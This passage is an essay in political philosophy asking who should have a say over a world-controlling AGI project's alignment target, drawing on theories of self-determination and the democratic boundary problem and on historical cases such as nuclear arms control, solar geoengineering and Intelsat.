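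Stilz imagines that France had annexed Libya in 2011 instead of supporting its revolution, then governed it justly and given Libyans the same rights as French citizens. Before the annexation, everyone in the two countries votes on it together. On her figures, the union would have about 72 million people, roughly 6 million of them Libyan. If we count everyone as a voter, the annexation could pass with the support of about 55% of the French, even if every Libyan voted no. Stilz thinks the annexation still seems wrong because Libya had no separate say, even though each Libyan had an equal vote.

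Peru's position in a world electorate would be weaker still. If all 34 million Peruvians opposed a proposal, it would pass with the support of 50.2% of everyone else. That might be fair for a single question that concerned the whole world, but the same electorate could also outvote Peruvians indefinitely on their schools, land and family law. MacAskill and Hadshar reject one person, one vote for governing an AGI project because digital citizens or artificial wombs could allow very fast population growth, so the country that grew fastest could take control.

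The histories of Ireland and Algeria offer some support for Stilz. Ireland elected members of the British House of Commons from 1801 until its independence, and France gave Algerians full citizenship with voting rights in the 1950s. Stilz thinks both peoples still had a just claim to independence.

Ypi thinks a vote in a larger state can do more for a people than formal independence. She points out that people in Guadeloupe and Martinique are full French citizens with representatives in both houses of the French parliament, and she thinks no colonial injustice is now being done to them. Some former French colonies in Africa are formally independent but still depend on France in almost all economic and political matters, and she thinks justice has not been restored there. On this view, Peruvians might do better with a real share in governing the project than with a sovereign parliament that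 had to follow the project's decisions. But Ypi thinks a people must agree to join such an association, so a world majority could not enrol Peru without its people's consent.

Much of the conflict comes from asking one electorate to decide everything. Goodin's worldwide electorate would leave nothing for Peruvians to decide for themselves. Young favours federalism, which combines self-rule with shared rule. For example, the world might decide together whether the AGI may ever disarm a country, while Peru decided how AGI systems treated its patients. Young would also let self-governing units deal with one another without going through a central authority, so Peru and Bolivia could agree on rules for a shared hospital system.

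A single alignment target could cover both the decisions that the world has to make together and those that each people could make for itself. A world electorate might vote for a target under which systems in Peru follow Peruvian law. That would restore much of what Peru had lost, but only until the same electorate voted to change the target. Peruvians therefore have a claim to a share in the world's joint decisions and a second claim to control over their own affairs that a world majority can't take away.

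### Did self-determination ever mean immunity from other countries?

A defender of the project could reply that peoples have never been immune from other countries' choices. Peru exports copper, so a slump in Chinese construction can upset its budget, and a rise in American interest rates can raise the cost of its debt. Nobody concludes that Peru has lost its self-determination. An AGI project's effects would be larger, but perhaps of the same kind.

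If Peru keeps its own government, that is a good reason to doubt that the project needs its permission for everything that affects Peruvians. Suppose the project invents a cheap substitute for copper and puts the country's copper mines out of business. Peruvians have a great deal at stake, which may give them a claim under the all-affected principle. But their complaint about self-determination is fairly weak if their parliament can still respond, for instance by taxing other industries or retraining miners.

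It is different when a board changes the rules for Peruvian pensions, because the board is making a decision that Peru's parliament would otherwise have made. The reply also leaves out the fact that countries have usually been able to respond to one another, which a controlling project could largely prevent.

On Young's account, peoples who believe that another's actions harm them have a claim to negotiate with it about those actions, within institutions where all the self-governing units have equal status. She would even suspend non-interference to stop one unit from dominating another or its own members. So if a laboratory in Peru were building a system that endangered other countries, the Peruvian government could not claim immunity from outside interference. But Young would have the units that could harm one another, including Peru, take part in deciding when to intervene, so the controlling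 AGI project could not decide this alone.

Ypi also thinks that peoples who come into contact have a duty to form a political association on fair terms, and that a people may act wrongly by turning down a fair offer. That still doesn't entitle anyone to force the association on that people, and she doubts that an offer backed by force is an offer at all.

### Peoples without a state

Many peoples have no state of their own. If the project promised to respect Peru's sovereignty, the promise would go to the government in Lima, and the indigenous peoples of the Amazon might gain nothing. They could even lose if the project's systems helped the government enforce a mining concession on their land. Young makes a similar objection to non-interference in general, which she thinks allows majorities to dominate the minorities inside their borders. People under authoritarian governments have a related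 problem.

Young treats indigenous peoples as the model for self-determination, although many theorists treat them as an exception. Almost none of these peoples want a separate state, and they usually live in small communities scattered among other people. They want control over land and resources as well as over language and religion. Many also want the surrounding state to help pay for their schools and health services. Young thinks a people too poor to govern itself needs such support to be self-determining, though critics call the demand contradictory. Under a controlling AGI project, a community of 2,000 people with no computing power could likewise do little with a right to run its own AI.

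Peru would be in a similar position. It would govern itself within reach of a far stronger power from which it could not secede. It would keep its language and holidays but lose control of much of its economy.

Stilz supports autonomy for indigenous peoples, but requires a group to have a territory and some representative institutions before it can claim self-determination. Young is more willing to include scattered peoples, and applies her account to Palestinians, who live in Israel, the occupied territories and neighbouring countries. She supported creating a Palestinian state, but doubted that two wholly separate states would suit peoples who lived so closely intermingled. She suggested a federation of many Jewish, Palestinian and mixed units. She also considered a single secular state with equal rights for every individual, but objected that it "gives no status to peoples".

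Her objection would apply to an alignment target that gave equal weight to each person's interests and recognised no groups. If 400 people speak a language, an AGI with that target might treat the language's survival as 400 individual preferences, and close their school whenever the money would do slightly more good elsewhere.

The same target could be dangerous for peoples who use land in ways that look inefficient. Ypi describes how the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel defended European colonies in North America as lawful. He argued that peoples who lived by hunting and herding used more land than they needed and had no reason to complain when more industrious nations took some of it. A system that sought the best use of land for everyone might reach a similar conclusion about a forest in the Amazon if a mine or a solar farm there would benefit millions of people. Ypi would object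 that the people of the forest had no equal part in making the rule that decided what happened to it. Her objection wouldn't rest on their having lived there first, because she doesn't think that settles who is entitled to land.

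## What is the case for letting the members or the host nation decide alone?

Outsiders might lose a great deal by having no say in a controlling AGI project, but excluding them might still be right if including them would make things worse. Some defenders of a narrower electorate would leave the decision to the host nation and its existing institutions. Others prefer a coalition of democracies, which would include more people but leave out most of humanity.

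### A people that can govern itself

Song (2012) argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that democracy requires equal political rights and something like an equal chance to use them, and that so far only states have provided both. A state decides what rights people have, enforces them, and runs the courts and welfare programmes that stop poverty from shutting people out of politics. Citizens of a stable state also come to trust one another enough to give up positions they care about so that a proposal can win wide support, expecting others to do the same for them later.

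Song thinks an electorate that changed with every decision would destroy this trust. People would spend most of their political energy arguing about who should vote, and representatives wouldn't know whom they answered to. A permanent world electorate would avoid those problems, but voters would feel little solidarity with billions of strangers, and each vote would count for almost nothing. She cites research that found the highest turnout in very small countries such as Malta.

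Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, adds that when people's interests are closely linked, the same majority is less likely to win every vote. He cites Thomas Christiano's idea of a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's basic interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. Solidarity also makes people more willing to obey laws they voted against, and less willing to impose policies that their fellow citizens would find intolerable.

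On this view, the host nation's voters may be a flawed electorate for choosing an alignment target, but they can debate the choice in shared institutions, compromise, and remove a government that chooses badly, none of which humanity as a whole can yet do.

Goodin's reply relies on his view that nearness was only ever a stand-in for affected interests. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* gives two reasons why neighbours would want a common government. Each neighbour's actions affect the others, so they can all gain by deciding together. Neighbours also deal with one another so often that standing rules take less effort than constant negotiation, much as employing staff takes a firm less effort than hiring new workers every morning. If one project's systems ran hospitals in Peru and banks in Kenya, both reasons would apply across borders.

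Goodin proposes a permanent upper tier of government that would deal only with matters that cross borders. Everyone affected by those matters would have a vote, and local voters would keep control of local matters. This largely answers Song's worry about instability, because it doesn't require a new electorate for every decision. A controlling AGI project might even create Christiano's common world, since nearly everyone's basic interests would depend on the same system. Song herself doubts that interests are linked in this way only within countries.

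Goodin defends equal votes in the upper tier by assuming that it would handle many different matters, so that people with little at stake in one would have more at stake in another. He doubts this works for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. A tier that dealt only with AGI might therefore have to weight its votes or take on more powers, and with enough powers it would start to look like the world state that Song opposes.

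Common interests don't guarantee trust, either. People in a divided country can depend on the same economy and still hate one another. Miller reports that theorists disagree about whether any group can develop solidarity by cooperating over time or whether it needs a shared identity first. The evidence on country size is also mixed. Song discusses a study by Andrew Rose in which larger countries scored better on a standard index of democracy. But she objects that the index rates Switzerland as fully democratic in the 1840s, long before Swiss women could vote.

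People may be more open to governing together than theorists assume. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. An international majority rejected a world government only when the question did not specify its form and the researchers weighted countries equally. But people who approve of a world government in a survey may not be willing to obey one after losing a vote.

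A bigger problem for the host nation is that Song's argument defends a world of many states, where each state mainly governs its own people and other states can respond to what it does. A controlling AGI project would end that arrangement. Americans' trust in one another would help them govern America, but it would give them no particular reason to look after Nigerians. Song also opposes a world state because it might become a tyranny, suppress cultural differences, or help a dominant power control everyone else. Those fears apply at least as strongly to one nation with the only AGI. So her argument is mainly a reason to stop any project from gaining that much control, and only a weak reason to let the host nation's voters use it.

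### Are existing institutions enough?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that more public participation in decisions about AI would be expensive and would largely duplicate institutions that democracies already have. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government.

If the United States is the host, this argument is fairly persuasive as applied to Americans, because they already have some control over the project through Congress. A separate public process for choosing the alignment target might mostly give extra influence to people with time to attend meetings.

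But Himmelreich's objection that a new vote would duplicate an existing one doesn't apply to a Nigerian, who has no vote for Congress. A defender of the host nation could answer that Nigeria's government represents her in dealings with other countries. Song relies on a similar idea. She thinks states can use treaties to limit the harm they do to outsiders, and can let foreign representatives speak in their legislatures, perhaps with a vote on some issues.

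These arrangements work best when both sides have something to offer. Britain might give French politicians seats in its parliament in return for seats in Paris, but Nigeria would have little to offer a project that controlled the world. Song warns that powerful states may offer only token representation. This danger would be much greater if one project were more powerful than all the other states combined.

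Another argument is that a government doesn't have to be legitimate in the eyes of outsiders at all. Rodin (2025) takes roughly this view in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, a reply to Abizadeh. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, he argues that a state's democratic legitimacy depends only on its own citizens. Otherwise, he thinks, the question of whether a decision is legitimate is never settled. He has a point, because a government could never act if it first had to satisfy every possible claimant.

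Still, Williams held that a state must be able to justify its power to everyone it rules, and a controlling AGI project might rule people who are not citizens of its host nation. If a state had to justify its power only to its citizens, it could make its rule over a population legitimate by refusing them citizenship, and many colonial governments did refuse citizenship to people they ruled.

### Would asking for everyone lead to no one?

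In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar recommend a coalition of democratic countries. They think this would be safer than a project run by one government, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist it. This is also an argument against letting the host nation decide alone. They base their recommendation on the risk of an accidental world government, and add that other considerations could outweigh it.

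Their least controversial reason for not including every country is that the United States would have to give up a lot of power. If other countries insisted on a global democracy, the United States might refuse to share the project with anyone, which could lead to something like autocracy.

Suppose a request for a coalition has a 70% chance of success, and the United States otherwise goes ahead alone. A request for a global body has a 10% chance of success, a 40% chance of leading to a coalition as a compromise, and a 50% chance of leaving the United States alone. If we value the global body at 100 and the United States acting alone at 0, requesting a coalition is better as long as a coalition is worth more than about 33. So people who think a coalition is much worse than a global body might still sensibly ask for one, even if they think excluding outsiders is unfair. Other probabilities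 could change the answer.

The argument from feasibility works much better as advice to other countries than as a defence of the United States. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he will return the child only if the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. They probably should, but the kidnapper can't use this argument to justify himself, because he is the one refusing to return the child. An American official who called a global body infeasible because the United States would never agree to it would be in a similar position.

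### Do most people want a strong leader?

MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. They cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of a strong leader or the military running their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31%.

The survey is almost certainly the one reported in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which covers 24 countries and uses nearly the same wording. Pew surveyed about 30,900 adults between February and May 2023. It counted people as supporting authoritarian government if they approved of either military rule or a strong leader who decides without interference from parliament or the courts, or both. Support ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India.

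Pew's own summary figure for all 24 countries is a median of 31%. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population. That weighting makes sense for predicting a worldwide vote, but India has about 40% of the people in these countries, so it alone would raise the average a lot.

According to Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems*, majorities of the same respondents in all 24 countries also thought representative democracy would be a good way to govern, with a median of 77%. In India, at least 35% of people must have approved of both representative democracy and some form of authoritarian rule. When interviewers asked an open question about how to improve democracy, hardly anyone suggested replacing it with something undemocratic, and the share reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain.

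These attitudes also exist in likely members of the coalition. The Independent reports figures of 32% for the United States and 37% for the United Kingdom from the same poll. A median of 58% across the 24 countries approved of letting experts make decisions instead of elected officials. This may be more relevant to AGI than support for military rule, because the project's board could easily present itself as a government of experts.

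More importantly, the survey question was about people's own countries. An Indian who wants a strong leader for India has no obvious reason to want one for the world, since that leader would probably be foreign. Supporters of strong leaders in India, Mexico and Kenya would have different people in mind. So the survey is very weak evidence of how a world electorate would vote on an AGI project.

This worry is stronger when applied to governments instead of voters. International bodies usually give seats to governments, and many governments don't answer to their people. A seat for a dictator might help him use AGI against his own population without giving them any say in the project. MacAskill and Hadshar say that we should be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power, which seems right. But an objection to letting dictators speak for their people doesn't justify excluding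 Indians or Indonesians because some of them told Pew they would like a strong leader.

### Eight orders of magnitude, then one

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue from the number of people represented. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people with representation is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. They add that future people, who will probably outnumber us, would lack representation either way.

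The scale measures moral diversity. A project that represents more people can take into account more views about what is valuable, which might help the long-term future go well. The ten-millionth person plausibly adds less diversity than the tenth. But applying the same scale to other political changes gives odd results.

| Change | Gain in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| From one ruler to a coalition of 800 million people | 8.9 |
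| From one ruler to a board of twelve | 1.1 |
| From a coalition of 800 million to eight billion | 1.0 |
| From a male electorate to one with as many women as men | 0.3 |

On this scale, replacing a dictator with a board of twelve is a slightly bigger improvement than giving 7.2 billion people a say, and giving women the vote is less than a third as big an improvement as either. Few people would accept that women's suffrage was such a minor reform.

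A coalition's size is not a very good measure of how many of the world's moral views it includes. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world has a better than 99.99% chance of including someone who holds any given view shared by 1% of humanity. A coalition of 800 million people from similar countries might include almost nobody who holds it. This does partly help MacAskill and Hadshar, since it suggests that a coalition could learn about most of the world's moral views without giving everyone a vote.

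The bigger problem is that excluded people mostly object to having no say. Under the coalition, 800 million people would have a share in ruling the world and 7.2 billion would not. Even if every opinion in Nigeria had supporters in America, Nigerians would still have no part in decisions that Americans made for them. MacAskill and Hadshar say they are judging the gain from the perspective of a flourishing long-term future, so they may not disagree. Someone who cares enough about that future could accept unequal standing in exchange for a safer project. But she would have to count it as a major drawback, and couldn't dismiss it as the loss of one order of magnitude.

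### Is there time to ask?

If a rival is a few months behind, a project that stops to consult the whole world may lose its lead. Outsiders might prefer to be excluded if including them would make the project lose to a ruthless competitor. This argument is serious, especially if the winner could make its advantage permanent.

A project with a larger lead has more time to consult outsiders. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a country with a larger lead has less need to race and can slow down later, when AI is between human level and superintelligence. A three-month consultation would use up an eighth of a two-year lead but would outlast a one-month lead. The case for excluding outsiders therefore gets weaker as the project becomes more dominant.

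Putting all development into one project might also intensify the race. The same Forethought note suggests China might respond by centralising its own development, trying harder to steal the American model weights, or blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the project by the need to beat China might then find pausing politically difficult. The note tentatively concludes that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power, though it calls the overall effect very unclear.

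Even in a dangerous race, only some decisions are urgent.

| Decision | Is it urgent? | Can the project undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a theft of the model weights | Yes, within hours | Usually |
| Pausing a training run | Often, within days | Yes |
| Adopting a temporary alignment target | Yes, before the system goes into use | Yes, if the system still accepts changes |
| Fixing an alignment target permanently | No | Perhaps never |
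| Disarming other countries | Only if an attack is close | Partly |
| Publishing the model weights | Rarely | No |

The argument from urgency is convincing for the first three. It doesn't support fixing the alignment target permanently, because a temporary one would deal with the emergency. Disarming other countries is the hardest case. The project might be unable to reveal good evidence of an attack, but it would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger.

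A project that controls AGI worldwide has, by definition, no close rival left to race, so the need for speed should end at about the time it gains control. Its leaders could argue that a new rival might appear, but that would always be possible, so the argument would justify excluding outsiders forever.

A promise to include outsiders once the race was over would help only if someone could enforce it. The Forethought note says that its researchers have seen no plan that comes close to ensuring that a centralised project would respect its checks and balances once it had enormous power. So a time limit on emergency powers would need outside enforcement in place before the project became that powerful. Governments could also do much of the consulting in advance. Since no controlling project exists in late 2026, they could already be discussing a temporary alignment target and who should help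 write its replacement. If they waste that time, they will be partly responsible for the later emergency.

### If no principle settles who decides

Valentini doubts that any general principle can determine who should make a decision. In *Who Should Decide*, she notes that some university departments let everyone vote on a new colleague, while others appoint a small committee or bring in outside experts. Large and divided departments may do better with a committee. She thinks the right choice depends on circumstances for democracy too. In her view, people have reason to want democratic institutions because they promote things like stability, equality and basic rights, but in a society with deep divisions and little trust, democracy might undermine these goods.

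A defender of the host nation could argue that, because the world is deeply divided and has little trust, democracy may be the wrong way to govern AGI, and that being affected by a project doesn't automatically entitle outsiders to a say in it. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017) likewise calls the boundary problem an "analytical distraction" in thinking about global reform.

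But if no general principle entitles outsiders to decide, none entitles the host nation either. Its leaders would have to show that deciding alone promoted the relevant values better than any feasible alternative. The values Valentini lists include equality, inclusion and freedom from domination, and a world under one nation's AGI would do badly on all three. The host nation would need a very strong case on security or stability to compensate.

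Valentini's discussion of Brexit suggests which decisions the host nation could make alone. She argues that when the terms of a contract change, either all the parties should take part in changing them or the new terms should leave the rights of anyone excluded as they were. The host nation could then decide by itself how to pay for the project or organise its laboratories. It couldn't adopt a target under which the AGI would overrule Peru's parliament, because that would take away a right Peruvians already had. This is only an analogy, since countries have signed no contract with an AGI project. Valentini also admits that it is debatable whether Britain broke an implicit contract with its EU residents, because every member state had the right to leave. But no comparable rule has ever given one country the right to take over the government of the others.

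## How were outsiders treated when earlier technologies let a few countries decide for all?

No country has ever controlled a technology as general as AGI, but small groups of countries have made decisions about earlier technologies that affected nearly everyone. A nuclear war could kill people in countries that took no part in it. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could change rainfall on every continent. In 1964 the United States was the only country ready to build a worldwide communications satellite system. What outsiders got varied considerably across these cases and depended heavily on what they could withhold.

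### The bomb

Britain was the first country to get a formal say over another country's atomic bomb. In 1943 it merged its research into the American project, and in the Quebec Agreement the two governments promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. In July 1945, Britain consented to the bomb's use against Japan. A year later, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from most American nuclear information. Britain had won its right of consent while its scientists were useful to the project, but it couldn't keep that right afterwards, and in 1948 it gave it up in return for promises of technical cooperation.

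In June 1946 the United States, still the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a plan presented by the financier Bernard Baruch. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, and no country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and it refused to give up the veto.

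On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The commission had twelve members when the UN had 55, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. The plan still failed, because it couldn't work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

Most outsiders eventually settled for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The UN General Assembly endorsed it by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and about 190 states have joined. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 kept their weapons, and the other members promised never to acquire any. In return, these other members were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

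The other countries had something to trade because many of them could have built bombs. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. But they gave a promise that inspectors could check and got one with no deadline in return. They had a second chance to bargain after 25 years, when a majority of members could decide how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a vote. Each of the five can also veto any amendment.

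The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly through deals between Washington and Moscow. None of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has disarmed, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty.

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, by then independent, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and the cases against the other six did not proceed. In 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the islands sued.

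In 2017, 122 countries without nuclear weapons, nearly two-thirds of the world's governments, voted to adopt a treaty banning them. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The treaty came into force in 2021 and more than 70 states have joined, but it binds only its members, so it hasn't removed a single warhead. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons less respectable over time, and it may, but so far it has done very little to control the weapons of states outside it.

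### Did the citizens of nuclear states decide?

Dahl, who had proposed the all-affected principle in 1970, argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that even Americans had largely lost democratic control of their country's nuclear weapons. In effect, they had handed the decisions to guardians, Plato's term for rulers who govern because of their superior knowledge. Dahl accepted that nuclear strategy needs technical knowledge that most voters lack. But it also requires moral judgments, such as how many deaths would be acceptable to defend an ally, and he thought experts had no special competence in making them.

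Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that under the US Constitution, Congress has to declare war and a large part of the population has to be willing to fight it. A conventional war needs huge numbers of people to carry weapons, and they can refuse. But a president can launch a nuclear attack with very few people's help, in less time than Congress would need to meet. Scarry concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, however carefully a government manages them.

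Public opinion has had more influence than these arguments might suggest. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, partly because parents were alarmed to learn that radioactive fallout was getting into their children's teeth and bones. People in other countries benefited too, because the same fallout reached voters in the countries doing the testing. Such public pressure doesn't help outsiders with harms that fall only on them.

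Scarry's argument seems particularly relevant to an AGI project. Nuclear weapons removed the need for large numbers of willing soldiers, but a government would still need soldiers, police and clerks to run a conquered country. If AGI systems could do those jobs, a few people could both threaten a population and govern it.

### Cooling the planet

In the novel that Fung and Gray use as their example, a billionaire can cool the planet alone because Texas is too libertarian to care and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. Foreign soldiers come to stop him and call their mission "climate peacekeeping".

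Spraying reflective particles from high-altitude aircraft to cool the planet would cost an estimated few billion dollars a year, which dozens of governments could afford. The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem. Without an agreement, the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone.

Bronislaw Szerszynski and colleagues argued in *Why Solar Radiation Management Geoengineering and Democracy Won't Mix* (2013) that the technology would pull politics towards autocracy. Its effects would be unequal and uncertain, so countries would fight over what it had done to them. Because there is only one climate to adjust, they thought control would have to be central and no community could choose a different setting. They also expected the reasons for using the technology to change over time and economic interests to shape its use, so people who agreed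 to one purpose might end up with another.

Joshua Horton and colleagues replied in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (2018) that technologies don't have fixed politics. They think democratic institutions are resilient enough to manage geoengineering, and that geoengineering might not concentrate power or require an unusual amount of rule by experts. They also deny that people have a basic democratic right to opt out. Citizens of a democracy can't opt out of its foreign policy, they argue, and that doesn't make foreign policy incompatible with democracy. Fung and Gray name one of Horton's co-authors, David Keith, as a promoter of research on the technology.

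Horton and his colleagues are probably right that geoengineering could be compatible with democracy, but their argument about opting out works best for people who took part in the decision. An American who opposes a war has at least voted for or against the government that started it, while a farmer in India would have no vote on the Texan's sulphur. So the dispute depends a good deal on which institution would be in charge, and no such institution exists. In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention called for restraint on geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, but the decision isn't legally binding and the United States has never joined the convention.

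Mexico faced a very small version of this problem in 2022, when Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", launched balloons from Baja California that carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide. In January 2023, after the launches had become public, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit such experiments. It complained that the company had given no notice and had not obtained consent from the government or nearby communities.

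Mexico was in a strong position because the balloons went up from its own territory. The following month the company launched more balloons from Nevada. A large programme in Nevada would cool Mexico about as much as one in Baja California, and Mexico's ban wouldn't apply to it. Similarly, a country could ban an AGI project's laboratories on its territory and still be affected by the project's decisions.

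### Intelsat

Outsiders fared best with communications satellites. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 as a consortium to own and run a worldwide satellite system, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) models its proposal for an AGI project on it. Anyone who wanted to telephone or broadcast across an ocean had a stake in the system. Whoever supplied the satellites also had political influence, because they could affect which foreign media people in poorer countries saw.

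According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and the money to build the satellite system alone. Congress had created a private company, Comsat, to lead the work, and its $200 million share offer was oversubscribed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised that they couldn't. The United States had already committed to an international system without consulting them, because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries.

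A later U.S. Senate report gives a more commercial explanation, that individual companies were unwilling to take the financial risk. This is hard to reconcile with the oversubscribed share offer or AT&T's plans for its own network.

American officials wanted to impress developing countries but kept them out of the negotiations because they expected those countries to demand one vote each. They negotiated with the Europeans instead. Because the Europeans bargained as a bloc, the Americans insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight.

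The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British printing of the 1964 treaty, lists 19 founding members. Each had votes equal to its share of the investment, which the negotiators had based on forecasts of telephone traffic. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The Vatican had 0.05%. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, which looks like a slip.)

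On ordinary matters the United States could outvote all the other members combined. But 14 kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the largest member's votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European government had to agree. If the committee hadn't decided after sixty days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, so the United States could go ahead with only Canada, Australia and Japan. Forethought notes that in practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

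Countries that joined later could have no more than 17% of the votes between them. This limit applied to all of Africa and Latin America, and to all of Asia except Japan. The founders' shares shrank in proportion as newcomers joined, so admitting them could not take the American share below about 50.6%.

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The treaty required a conference on permanent arrangements, and those arrangements had to let every member contribute to general policy. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans expected to bargain from a stronger position later, and the Americans tried to prolong the interim period. The treaty's target date for new rules was 1 January 1970, but they came into force in February 1973, under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971).

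| | Rules from 1964 | Rules from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Fixed share of investment | Share of actual use |
| Largest member | 61.0% | At most 40% |
| Could it block a major decision alone? | Yes | No |
| Smaller members | At most 17% for all later members together | One vote per state in an assembly, and up to five board seats for regional groups |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |

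Under the 1973 rules, a major decision passed if at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes supported it. The United States could prevent such a majority with its 40% of the votes. But a decision also passed if all but three board members supported it, whatever their share of the votes, so the United States needed three allies, however small, to be sure of blocking it. By 1996, Comsat's share of the investment had fallen to 19%, though it was still the largest, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

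### Why the United States gave up its majority

The promise to renegotiate doesn't fully explain why the United States accepted these rules. The interim arrangements stayed in force until new ones replaced them, and the INTELSAT agreement needed approval from members holding at least two-thirds of the old quotas. The United States still held more than half of those quotas, so it could have refused to sign and kept its majority.

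Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from December 1969, said in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985) that Comsat had come to see the change as inevitable. Membership rose from 69 to 79 countries during the 27 months of talks. Comsat also expected other countries' use of the satellites to grow faster than America's, which would have reduced Comsat's share anyway. Still, Washburn thought the company's chairman at the time took the outcome as something like a personal defeat.

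The United States also needed other countries' cooperation. The satellites were useless without ground stations abroad, and an international body, in which each country had one vote, allocated the radio frequencies. By 1971 the Americans also had less to lose by giving up votes, because they had already got what they most wanted from their early control. They had made the main design decision, choosing a type of satellite that could serve poor countries cheaply, and the system had covered every inhabited continent since 1969.

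The United States still had the rockets that other countries needed. Until Ariane arrived in 1979, Europe had no rocket of its own that could carry large communications satellites to high orbit, and some governments there wanted a separate regional satellite system. Under a position described in State Department records from the early 1970s, the sponsors of such a system would have to persuade two-thirds of Intelsat's assembly that it would do no significant economic harm. According to the same records, this reading would limit an earlier American promise to launch European satellites. Washburn stressed that the assembly's findings were only recommendations, but a country that needed an American rocket would have found them hard to ignore. Outsiders in an AGI project could likewise win seats on its board but still depend on whoever owned the data centres.

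Washburn thought developing countries felt "pretty well represented" by the end, although he had helped negotiate the deal. Besides gaining votes, they benefited from a rule that Intelsat charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition later forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. That arrangement lasted as long as rich countries supported it. According to Forethought, the end of the Cold War left the United States with less reason to court poorer countries, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

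### Where the comparisons break down

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. After that, each nuclear power had to worry about the others, and non-nuclear states could hope to build bombs or find a protector. A controlling AGI project might be able to stop anyone else from building a rival system. If so, it would lack the reason nuclear powers had for offering the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was that other states might build their own bombs. Nuclear weapons are also a poor tool for everyday government, because a country that can destroy another still can't use a bomb to decide, for example, who receives a pension there.

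Although a nuclear attack is irreversible, a country can give up its nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Giving up an AGI project's power would be harder if other countries' hospitals and banks ran on its systems.

Geoengineering has almost the opposite problem to a single AGI project, because too many countries could do it. An agreement would have to restrain all of them, but they could also restrain one another, for instance by threatening to stop trading with a country that acted alone. With a single AGI project, there would be only one party to restrain, but perhaps nobody could restrain it. The reflective particles used in geoengineering fall out of the air within a year or two, so the effects of an early mistake would fade. After decades of use, though, stopping suddenly would bring back the suppressed warming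 very quickly, so the world would depend on whoever kept the programme going.

Intelsat is closest to the AGI case in that one country had the technology and others didn't. But the United States agreed to share control partly because it expected its dominance to decline. Forethought points out that if American dominance in AI were growing, the United States might be less willing to trade later influence for early control. A project that expected to be much stronger in five years would have good reason to delay any permanent settlement.

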